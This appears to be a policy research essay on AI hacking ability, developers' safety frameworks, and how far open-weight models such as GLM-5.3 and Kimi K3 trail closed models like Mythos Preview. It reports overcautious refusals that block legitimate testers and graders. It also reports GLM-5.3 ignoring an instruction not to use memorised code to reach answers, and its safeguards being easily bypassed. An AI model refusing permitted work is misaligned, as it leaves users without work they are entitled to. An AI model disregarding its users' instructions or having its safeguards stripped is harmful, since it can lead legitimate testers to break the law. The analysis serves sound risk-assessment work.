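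A high refusal rate can also mean that a model turns away legitimate users. A model that refused every request would get a perfect safeguards score but be useless to defenders. Opus 4.7 stopped SaferAI's testers, who were legitimate users, from finishing their work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused to grade 12 of the responses in Emmerson and colleagues' comparison with human graders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its model-sharing platform.

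CAISI partly avoided this problem by giving each of its 30 requests an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. Hardly any defender would send such a request, so refusing it hinders almost no defensive work. Refusals of the ExploitBench tasks are harder to interpret, since a software maintainer might set the same task to check whether a reported flaw is real. Refusing it may stop an attacker or delay a repair. OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol complied with very few advanced security requests from users without special access is ambiguous for the same reason. A fair comparison would also count how often each model refuses ordinary defensive work, which CAISI did not measure.

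### Who has published a threshold for hacking?

Some developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out in advance which abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, and all nine covered hacking. The nine companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, G42 and Magic.

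Companies commit to very different actions when a model reaches a risk threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical level and Meta cannot reduce the risk. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, says only that it will take "strict, proactive measures" when a model could facilitate cybersecurity threats, which leaves the measures almost entirely unspecified.

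According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic's framework covered hacking in late 2025 but set formal thresholds only for weapons of mass destruction and for AI that can do AI research. A few months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, which suggests that a company can be careful without a formal threshold.

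Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among the companies that had not published a safety framework, along with Mistral and the Chinese developer MiniMax. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not among the twenty signatories METR lists. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* reported that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risks. Six months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without a safety framework and did not answer TechCrunch's questions about the model, according to The Next Web.

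A missing framework doesn't prove that a company has no internal rules. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades the same nine developers as Emmerson and colleagues' ranking, relies mostly on public documents, plus a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to that survey. Z.ai was one of the five companies that completed it.

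| Developer | Safety framework, December 2025 | Completed the 2026 survey | Hacking safety score, September 2026 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Covers hacking, without a formal threshold for it | Yes | 73 |
| xAI | Has thresholds and covers hacking | No | 71 |
| OpenAI | Has thresholds and covers hacking | Yes | 68 |
| Z.ai | None published | Yes | 61 |
| Google | Has thresholds and covers hacking | Yes | 52 |
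| Alibaba | None published | No | 48 |
| Meta | Has thresholds and covers hacking | Yes | 34 |
| DeepSeek | None published | No | 24 |
| Mistral | None published | No | 10 |

Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee a good score. Z.ai hasn't published one but scored higher than Google and Meta, which have, although the three highest-scoring companies all have one. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve frameworks and found them weak by its standards. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or check whether it had done what it promised. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54% on the paper's grading, three times the median.

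Even a vague framework gives customers and governments something to hold a company to. Before releasing GLM-5.2, Z.ai had not said publicly what level of hacking ability would make it delay a release or withhold the weights. That decision matters more for an open-weight developer than for OpenAI or Anthropic, which can still tighten their filters or withdraw a model after release.

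## How long does one developer's restraint delay access from another source?

A developer that withholds a cyber-capable model delays attackers only until they can get a comparable model with weaker safeguards from someone else. In the best-documented case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the delay was just under five months if Z.ai's GLM-5.3 counts as comparable, and longer if it doesn't.

Researchers usually measure the capability lag rather than the delay in access. The lag is the time between a model's release and a rival group's release of a comparable model, regardless of safeguards. Anyone can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so the lag of open-weight developers behind closed laboratories is a reasonable estimate of the delay. The delay is shorter if a closed laboratory with weak filters catches up first.

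### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On that schedule, the weights would be released around 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement.

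Whether GLM-5.3 had caught up by then is disputed. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in September that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, is much less worried about open models than Anthropic, but he agrees that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold Mythos Preview had set.

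Exploit building is only part of hacking, though, and GLM-5.3 looks further behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before late August is January or February, before Mythos Preview. At that pace, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have arrived in October or November. The US government estimated GLM-5.3's lag at about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. That would make it level with closed models from late April, shortly after Anthropic's announcement. A delay of five to seven months fits all of these estimates.

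Attackers who needed less than Mythos Preview's full ability had a shorter wait. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month and finished the cyber range "The Last Ones" as often as Mythos Preview had in its first test. Anyone could use GPT-5.5, although attackers had to get past OpenAI's filters. By the summer, CAISI counted four generally available closed models that had finished the range. When attackers wanted to break into small, weakly defended networks, Anthropic's restraint therefore mattered mainly if they couldn't get past another company's filters.

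### How AISI measured the lag

AISI published the most detailed measurement of this delay in July 2026. For each of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, it looked for an earlier closed model that had done about equally well and counted the months between the two releases. AISI calls this gap "preparation time", during which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get similar capabilities without the same safeguards.

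Its main test was a set of 70 short tasks, including finding and exploiting flaws, analysing compiled programs, attacking websites and breaking encryption. AISI sorted them by the experience a human would need. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 needed one to three years of security experience, 19 needed three to ten years and eight needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

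At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

The lag was longer on cyber ranges. AISI ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when it was new. AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore understates V4-Pro's lag on this range, which was more than seven months.

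Open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in each comparison solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so an attacker's costs may differ. At the advertised prices, one Opus run costs as much as about 70 V4-Pro runs. The extra attempts would help an attacker if success depends partly on luck, but not if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

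AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly. It gives the range results less weight because it has only a few ranges and can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The estimated lag also depends on which closed models were available for comparison. If GLM-5.2 was somewhat better than Opus 4.6 but much worse than Mythos Preview, the method would still give a lag of four months.

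The most important limit is that GLM-5.2 caught up only with models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

Other estimates mostly fall in the same range. CAISI (2026) also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability comparable to Opus 4.6's. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, which compares models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert, puts the earlier GLM-5 5.7 months behind.

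| Open-weight model | Source of the estimate | Test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | Length of tasks for human experts | 5.7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | "The Last Ones" | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | "The Last Ones" | Just under 7 months |
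| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | CAISI's hacking tests | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | US government, in The Straits Times | Government hacking tests | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Epoch AI's hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether hacking ability spreads faster or slower than other abilities. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months in general capability since January 2026, less than Barry's figure for hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than in general ability, where it matched GPT-5.2, a model six months older. The two groups use different tests, which may fully explain the disagreement.

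### Kimi K3 on two kinds of attack

AISI left Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 out of its study because Moonshot had not yet published the weights. It tested the model separately with CAISI, and the two institutes released preliminary results on 23 July, a week after Kimi K3 became available through a hosted service. Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, TechInformed reports. A licence is unlikely to deter criminals, though it can bind companies that want to obey the law.

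On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed only one of ten runs, so its true success rate could be below 1% or above 40%. Still, AISI had reported the first complete run by any model only about three and a half months earlier.

Kimi K3 was much further behind at building exploits. It scored 32% of the available points on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It failed to run its own code through any of the 41 flaws.

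Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop its attempts, so these scores reflect its ability rather than its tendency to refuse. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a few tests. They based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than those for other models.

### Why followers catch up

Developers build a model in two main stages. They first train a base model on a huge amount of text and code, which takes a great deal of computing power. In post-training, they teach it to carry out tasks, often by letting it practise and rewarding it when it succeeds. A developer can keep improving a model through post-training without building a new base model.

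On its page *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says that the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training. By Z.ai's own measurements, this post-training more than doubled the score on ExploitBench. Z.ai announced the two models only two months apart. A follower's current ability can therefore be a poor guide to how far it is from the next threshold.

Z.ai also says that the model's hacking ability grew faster than expected as it scaled up post-training, and calls the ability "emergent". Axios, however, reports that the company deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. Both could be true if Z.ai trained for discovery and the model turned out to be better at exploitation than planned. Where the ability comes from affects how much control developers have over it. A company can decide not to train a model for hacking, but if the skill comes from training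 it to program, limiting that skill would also mean giving up some progress in programming.

Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general progress in coding and reasoning, which supports the second possibility. Few developers would give up that progress. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in *International AI Safety Report* that strong coding ability is valuable for legitimate work but also useful for attacks, so limiting it can conflict with a developer's commercial goals. They add that open-weight and closed developers often adopt each other's techniques. A follower can learn what works from published methods, without repeating all the leader's failed experiments.

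Distillation, or training a model on a rival model's outputs, is a more controversial explanation. In April 2026 a White House memorandum accused foreign actors of running secret distillation campaigns against American laboratories. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, later accused Moonshot of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder reports no direct evidence for this accusation, such as records of the accounts involved.

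The Decoder offers an indirect argument that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable's outputs. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would include plenty of good programming but few good exploits. Training on them would explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests and poorly on ExploitBench. But Moonshot could have produced the same pattern without distillation, by training less on exploits. Kimi K3 also appeared only five weeks after Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended Fable during that period, so Moonshot would have had to collect and use the outputs quickly.

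The White House memorandum said that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes this. He tested models on ten scenarios based on vulnerabilities that he and his colleagues had found, including one that allowed account takeovers at a large American bank. The details were not public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Two models that critics say were distilled from Claude Opus 4.6 did better than it did: GLM 5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still beat GLM 5.1.

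Ten scenarios are a small sample, and outsiders can't check them because they are private. But if the result holds, these models must have learned a good deal from something other than their alleged teacher, whether or not distillation took place.

Distillation is an even weaker explanation for GLM-5.3's skill at building exploits, because Z.ai would have had few opportunities to collect expert exploits from Mythos Preview or the filtered Fable 5. Withholding a model keeps rivals from training on its outputs, which probably lengthens the delay somewhat, but they can still do their own post-training.

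### One release is enough

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a general form of this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. Each person estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and some estimates are wrong. If the action is harmful, the person who most overestimates its benefits may take it even if everyone else holds back and nobody is malicious or unusually careless.

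Suppose that N developers all have a dangerous model, and each publishes its weights with probability p. Each one holds back with probability 1 − p. If their decisions are independent, they all hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one release is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten developers have the same capability and each independently has a 10% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If one of the ten promises never to publish, the chance falls only to 61%. If all ten halve their chances to 5%, it falls to 40%. When many developers have the same capability, one developer's promise therefore reduces the chance of publication much less than a modest change by all of them.

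This calculation fits April 2026 poorly because at most a few developers, not ten, had a model like Mythos Preview. While N is that small, one developer's restraint can determine whether the capability becomes available. That restraint matters less as followers catch up and N grows, and the capability lag determines how long that takes.

Developers also differ in how likely they are to publish. A company that has built its business on open-weight models is far more likely to publish than one that sells access to closed models. If nine developers each have a 10% chance of publishing and a tenth has a 90% chance, the chance of at least one release is 96%, only slightly higher than the tenth developer's chance alone. Even such a company's chance of publishing can change, as Z.ai showed by delaying GLM-5.3's weights.

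The decisions are also not independent, because developers see many of the same test results and may answer to the same government. For instance, a Chinese rule against publishing the weights of strong hacking models could stop Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek together. When developers tend to make the same choice, the chance of at least one release falls below 65%. If all ten always decided alike, it would be only 10%.

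Developers may also do the opposite of what their rivals do. If the leading laboratories withhold their models, a smaller company can win customers by publishing a comparable one, and a second release would then attract less attention. This behavior raises the chance of at least one release above 65%. If exactly one of the ten developers always published, each could have a 10% chance of being that developer, but a release would be certain. The formula therefore can't give a realistic probability unless we know something about how developers respond to each other.

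The curse also applies only if the release would be a mistake. Lambert argued in October that even an open-weight Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends more than it created a new kind of danger, although by the end of that month he was "nervous" about this view. If he is right, the developer who goes ahead does less harm than the argument implies.

### A constant lag behind a moving frontier

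With a steady lag of, say, six months, attackers can today get models that match the best closed models of six months ago. If closed models keep improving, the models available to attackers improve at the same pace, so a steady lag does not mean that less careful developers are under control.

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures the length of task, in hours of expert work, that a model completes half the time. For the best closed models of early 2026, this was a little over three hours, and it had been doubling every 5.7 months. As a rough illustration, an open-weight model that trails by 5.7 months can handle tasks about half as long, or about an hour and a half. If the doubling rate and the lag hold for another 17 months, the best closed models will handle tasks of about 25 hours and open-weight models about 12. Open-weight models will still be 5.7 months behind, but attackers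 will have tools that can handle tasks eight times as long as before.

Attackers may also be able to make up some of the lag by spending more. When researchers reran the tasks that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed with up to 10 million tokens, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the usual rate of progress, that improvement would have taken about ten months. Open-weight models may not all gain as much, but low prices make such long runs easier to afford.

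The leading closed models are already well ahead of Mythos Preview. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance since April. According to The Jakarta Post, AISI staff spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Costs are also falling. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost about 60% less, according to Help Net Security.

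OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by early November. If the lag of 4 to 7 months holds, an open-weight equivalent will appear by June 2027. It may take longer, since AISI has not shown that open-weight models can keep up with jumps of this size, and their developers might decide not to publish the weights. If one is published, anyone who downloads it could run it without safeguards, much as AISI ran GPT-6 Astra.

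How far an attacker's model trails the best closed model may not matter if the attacker has a particular target. A better model from OpenAI or Anthropic does not make a network safer if Kimi K3 can already break into it. The owner has to fix the flaws or add defences, and delay is useful to the extent that owners do this before an attacker gets a sufficiently capable model.

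## What did the release of GLM-5.3's weights show?

In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for Chrome's V8 engine about as often as Mythos Preview. OpenAI and Anthropic had newer models that were clearly better at building exploits by the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so the release did not give attackers the best hacking ability that existed. Outside testers later examined the model that resulted from Z.ai's two weeks of safety testing.

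### The announcement of 14 August

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 with results from three hacking tests. CyberGym tests whether a model can review code, find flaws and confirm that they are real, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether it can build exploits.

| Test (Z.ai's figures) | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
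| CyberGym, share of 1,507 tasks | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench, share of points | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 40.0% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed out of 869 in six hours | 130 | 39 | 70 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

Z.ai's page, *GLM-5.3*, labels the second-to-last column Fable 5, but Baptista and Chen attribute that column's CyberGym and ExploitBench figures to Mythos 5. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes those figures and the ExploitGym figure to Mythos 5. They are probably right, because the public Fable 5 passes hacking requests to Opus 4.8, which could hardly have scored 78% on ExploitBench.

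GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym means little. It led Mythos 5 by 0.7 percentage points, or about ten tasks, and attempted each task only once, so a second run could easily reverse the order. At building exploits, it was far behind Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though slightly ahead of Opus 4.8.

Baptista and Chen noted that nobody had independently verified these results. Z.ai also had a financial reason to look strong. Its shares had risen more than 2,000% from its January stock-market listing to late June, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Still, a company that only wanted to impress investors might have left out the two tests it lost badly.

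### Two weeks of restricted access

Z.ai held back the weights while it tested the model with vetted security partners. Customers could already use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's online service, but KrASIA reports that Z.ai planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users at first. This resembled the vetting at OpenAI and Anthropic, but DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai's restrictions were temporary. Once Z.ai published the weights in late August, people with their own copy no longer needed its approval.

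Z.ai released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. The licence doesn't prohibit any particular use, so Z.ai can't invoke it against someone who uses Flash for hacking.

Two weeks is also a short time to repair software. Alongside the model, Z.ai opened a public ledger of flaws reported by its partners. On 18 August the ledger listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them rated critical or high, according to an analysis on noze.it also titled *GLM-5.3*. Only 53 had been disclosed. The other 2,383 were under embargo, which normally gives maintainers time to prepare a fix before the details become public. Under Z.ai's schedule, maintainers had ten more days before anyone could download the model and search the same projects.

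ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) presents the 2,436 flaws as the result of trials in which universities and security firms used the model. According to the ledger, one company, Clouditera Security, submitted 1,364 of them, or 56%, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities submitted another 537. The analysis on noze.it concludes that these numbers describe a disclosure programme, not a model. They don't show how many of the flaws GLM-5.3 could have found without experts to direct it and check its work.

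### Did Z.ai train the model to hack?

According to a summary of Z.ai's announcement on news.baeke.info (2026), the company deliberately added data about finding vulnerabilities to the training material and expected the model to get better at detecting flaws. This largely reconciles Z.ai's word "emergent" with Axios's report that the company trained the model to find flaws. If this account is accurate, Z.ai intended to train a security skill and was surprised only by how strong it became.

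According to the same summary, Z.ai also trained the model on large numbers of software-generated tasks that resembled real engineering, with steps that depended on each other and information the model had to uncover. A separate AI agent checked that each task could be solved. Using records of the model's attempts, Z.ai closed loopholes that would have let it earn a reward without doing the work. Building an exploit requires a similar chain of dependent steps, so this practice could plausibly have made GLM-5.3 better at it even when the tasks had nothing to do with security.

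Z.ai's scores are consistent with this explanation. Between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the CyberGym score rose by about seven points, while the ExploitBench score more than doubled and the number of completed ExploitGym tasks more than tripled. The model therefore improved most at building exploits, although Z.ai says it was aiming to improve flaw-finding. This evidence is weaker than it looks because GLM-5.2 could already do more than three quarters of the CyberGym tasks, which left less room for improvement. Data about vulnerabilities may also teach a model a good deal about exploiting them. Outsiders would need to see the training data to separate these effects.

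The surprise does not explain the decision to publish, since Z.ai knew how capable the model was when it announced the two-week delay.

### What CAISI and Japan's institute found

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading US systems. In July CAISI had ranked Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model of June, so the lead among open-weight models changed twice in about two months. The estimated gap for GLM-5.3 is at the short end of the 4 to 7 months that AISI had measured for GLM-5.2.

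Japan's AI Safety Institute, housed in the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency, followed on 30 October with an evaluation of exploit building. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as the previous model, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai had claimed an improvement of about that size, so its claim now has support from a public body that is neither American nor a competitor.

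### Fifty exploits against fifty-six

Anthropic published the most direct comparison of GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on 29 September. It ran both models on ExploitBench and counted only complete exploits as successes. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (13.7%).

The difference of 1.5 percentage points is too small for a test of this size to distinguish from chance. If the attempts were independent of each other, the standard error of the difference would be:

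√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the models' success rates runs from a 3-point advantage for GLM-5.3 to a 6-point advantage for Mythos Preview. The test therefore doesn't show that either model is better, or that they are equal. If Mythos Preview's true advantage were 6 points, it would succeed about one and a half times as often as GLM-5.3, which would matter to an attacker.

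The attempts were not independent, though. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, so 410 attempts amount to ten per flaw if Anthropic divided them evenly. Some flaws are much easier to exploit than others. In May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built a complete exploit for 21 of the 41 and none for the other 20, counting two variants of the test together. Attempts at the same flaw therefore tend to succeed or fail together, so ten of them are weaker evidence of how a model would do on new flaws than ten attempts at ten different flaws would be.

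Statisticians correct for this with a design effect, the factor by which such grouping increases the variance of an estimate:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of attempts per flaw, and ρ measures how similar the results for the same flaw are, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.3 and there are ten attempts per flaw, the design effect is 3.7, and the 410 attempts are equivalent to only about 111 independent ones. The confidence interval then runs from roughly 7 points in GLM-5.3's favour to 10 points in Mythos Preview's. Both models faced the same flaws, so comparing them flaw by flaw would recover some of the lost precision and show how many different flaws each could exploit. Fifty successes could mean ten each on five flaws or two each on twenty-five, and a model that exploited twenty-five flaws would be much more useful to an attacker who needs an exploit for a particular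 one.

Z.ai's ExploitBench score of 54.4% is compatible with Anthropic's 12.2% because Z.ai reported the share of points, which includes credit for partial progress. Z.ai also combined the achievements from three rounds for each flaw. In July, CAISI gave Mythos Preview 57% of the points. GLM-5.3 is therefore close to Mythos Preview on both measures, although CAISI and Z.ai may have tested under different conditions.

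### Anthropic's other tests

Anthropic also used an internal benchmark in which a model must take control of what a program executes. On 100 randomly selected tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4%, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview, a difference that could again easily be due to chance. Kumari reports that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved none of these tasks. This suggests a real advance but doesn't prove one, because a model that could solve 3% of such tasks would still fail all 100 about one time in twenty. The ExploitBench results and the Japanese evaluation are better evidence that GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2.

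Anthropic's researchers then worked with GLM-5.3 in isolated environments to look for unknown flaws in real software. In one session the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in the software of network devices. Searching for unknown flaws is closer to an attacker's work than exploiting one that a benchmark supplies. But specialists directed the model, so it is unclear how far a beginner would have got.

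In an experiment, the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash used public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and a second known one to combine the two into an exploit. The model worked for eight hours, which cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, and needed 20 minutes of a person's attention.

Fasano and colleagues also found that GLM-5.3's safeguards were easy to bypass or remove. The same bypass attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

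Anthropic is a competitor and benefits if customers and governments see open-weight models as dangerous. That is a reason for caution about its conclusion that GLM-5.3 "significantly" increases what malicious actors can do, which depends on judgements about attackers that no benchmark measures. The test scores are easier to trust. They agree fairly well with CAISI's estimate, since the best US models four months earlier were Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Z.ai itself claims a large improvement. Anthropic also had some reason not to want this result, because a rival's downloadable model did about as well as one that Anthropic had offered only to selected customers.

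### Irregular's attack scenarios

ExploitBench tests one step of an attack. Irregular, an AI security company, tested whether GLM-5.3 could combine many steps, using CyScenarioBench, which Anthropic had used to compare its access tiers. According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), Irregular gave the unmodified official release 13 scenarios based on real incidents. In each one, the model had to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on earlier ones and recover when an approach failed.

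GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it started from a foothold in one application, reached internal services, coordinated work on several machines and extracted the target data. It wrote its own scripts and fixed them when they broke.

"At least once" is a generous standard, because a scenario that the model completes in one attempt out of many counts as much as one it completes every time. It may be the right standard for an attacker who can keep trying without being noticed, but the success rate per attempt matters more against a company that blocks intruders after the first failure.

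The published version of GLM-5.3 attempted every attack that Irregular requested, despite any changes Z.ai made during its two weeks of safety testing.

### Answers recalled from memory

A separate Irregular test gives reason to doubt some of the flaw-finding scores. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A review found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original program can notice that a line has changed without understanding why the new version is dangerous. These successes were not necessarily false, however, because the remembered code provided an early clue in some runs and only supported a finding the model had already made in others.

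When an attacker uses a model to look for a zero-day, the model usually hasn't memorized a clean version of the code, because the flaw is in the version everyone uses. A test with planted flaws can therefore overstate how well a model would find real ones. CyberGym may have the same problem if its programs were in GLM-5.3's training data. Z.ai removed the programs' version histories and blocked most internet access during its run, but Irregular warns that cutting off the internet doesn't erase what a model has already learned. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory too, so this is no reason to discount GLM-5.3's scores more heavily than theirs. The finding also doesn't concern the 13 attack scenarios.

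In another test, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. This is mainly a concern for legitimate users. A penetration tester has permission to attack only certain systems, and a model that ignores instructions could cause the tester to break the law.

Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment on Irregular's findings, according to The Straits Times. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters that China's AI industry needed more safety testing and that he expected its leading laboratories to take corrective measures.

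### April's standard and the newer models

Anthropic released Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, two months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. By Z.ai's own figures, Mythos 5 completed almost twice as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.3, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed more than twice as many. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September, days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

The gap was even wider in attacks with several stages. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that in Irregular's separate assessments of leading closed models, GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios and another model completed 12 of 12. The scenarios were not identical to GLM-5.3's and may have been easier or harder, but only a very large difference in difficulty could account for 9 of 10 against GLM-5.3's 3 of 13. Irregular had first seen progress like GLM-5.3's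 in GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, eight months before Z.ai's announcement.

GLM-5.3 appears to match Mythos Preview at building an exploit for a known flaw, but there is much less evidence that it does so at other tasks. Anthropic's comparison didn't include an attack on a network. Defenders with access to Mythos 5 or OpenAI's specialised models still had better tools than an attacker using GLM-5.3. Those without such access could at least download GLM-5.3.

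### The cost of a private copy

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 750 gigabytes, and a computer needs to hold them in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed. A good home computer has perhaps 32 or 64 gigabytes. Running the full model privately therefore requires a server with several data-centre processors, which a state agency or a successful ransomware group can buy or rent but a curious teenager generally can't.

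Other people are lowering this barrier by compressing the model. Its Hugging Face page listed 37 compressed versions, which need less memory but may lose some accuracy. Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, needs less than half the memory of the full model. The page also showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, but this is a poor measure of how many people use the model, since one user or automated system can download it many times.

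Using a hosted copy is far cheaper, as the $20.40 exploit illustrates, but the host may be watching.

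## Can security products and agent software spread the capability further?

Security products and free agent software can make an open-weight model more effective, especially at finding flaws. They seem to help less with building exploits. Investigators have linked a few of these programs to real attackers, and the ones they named were all free to download. No comparable case involves a product a vendor sold.

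### Model, harness and customer rules

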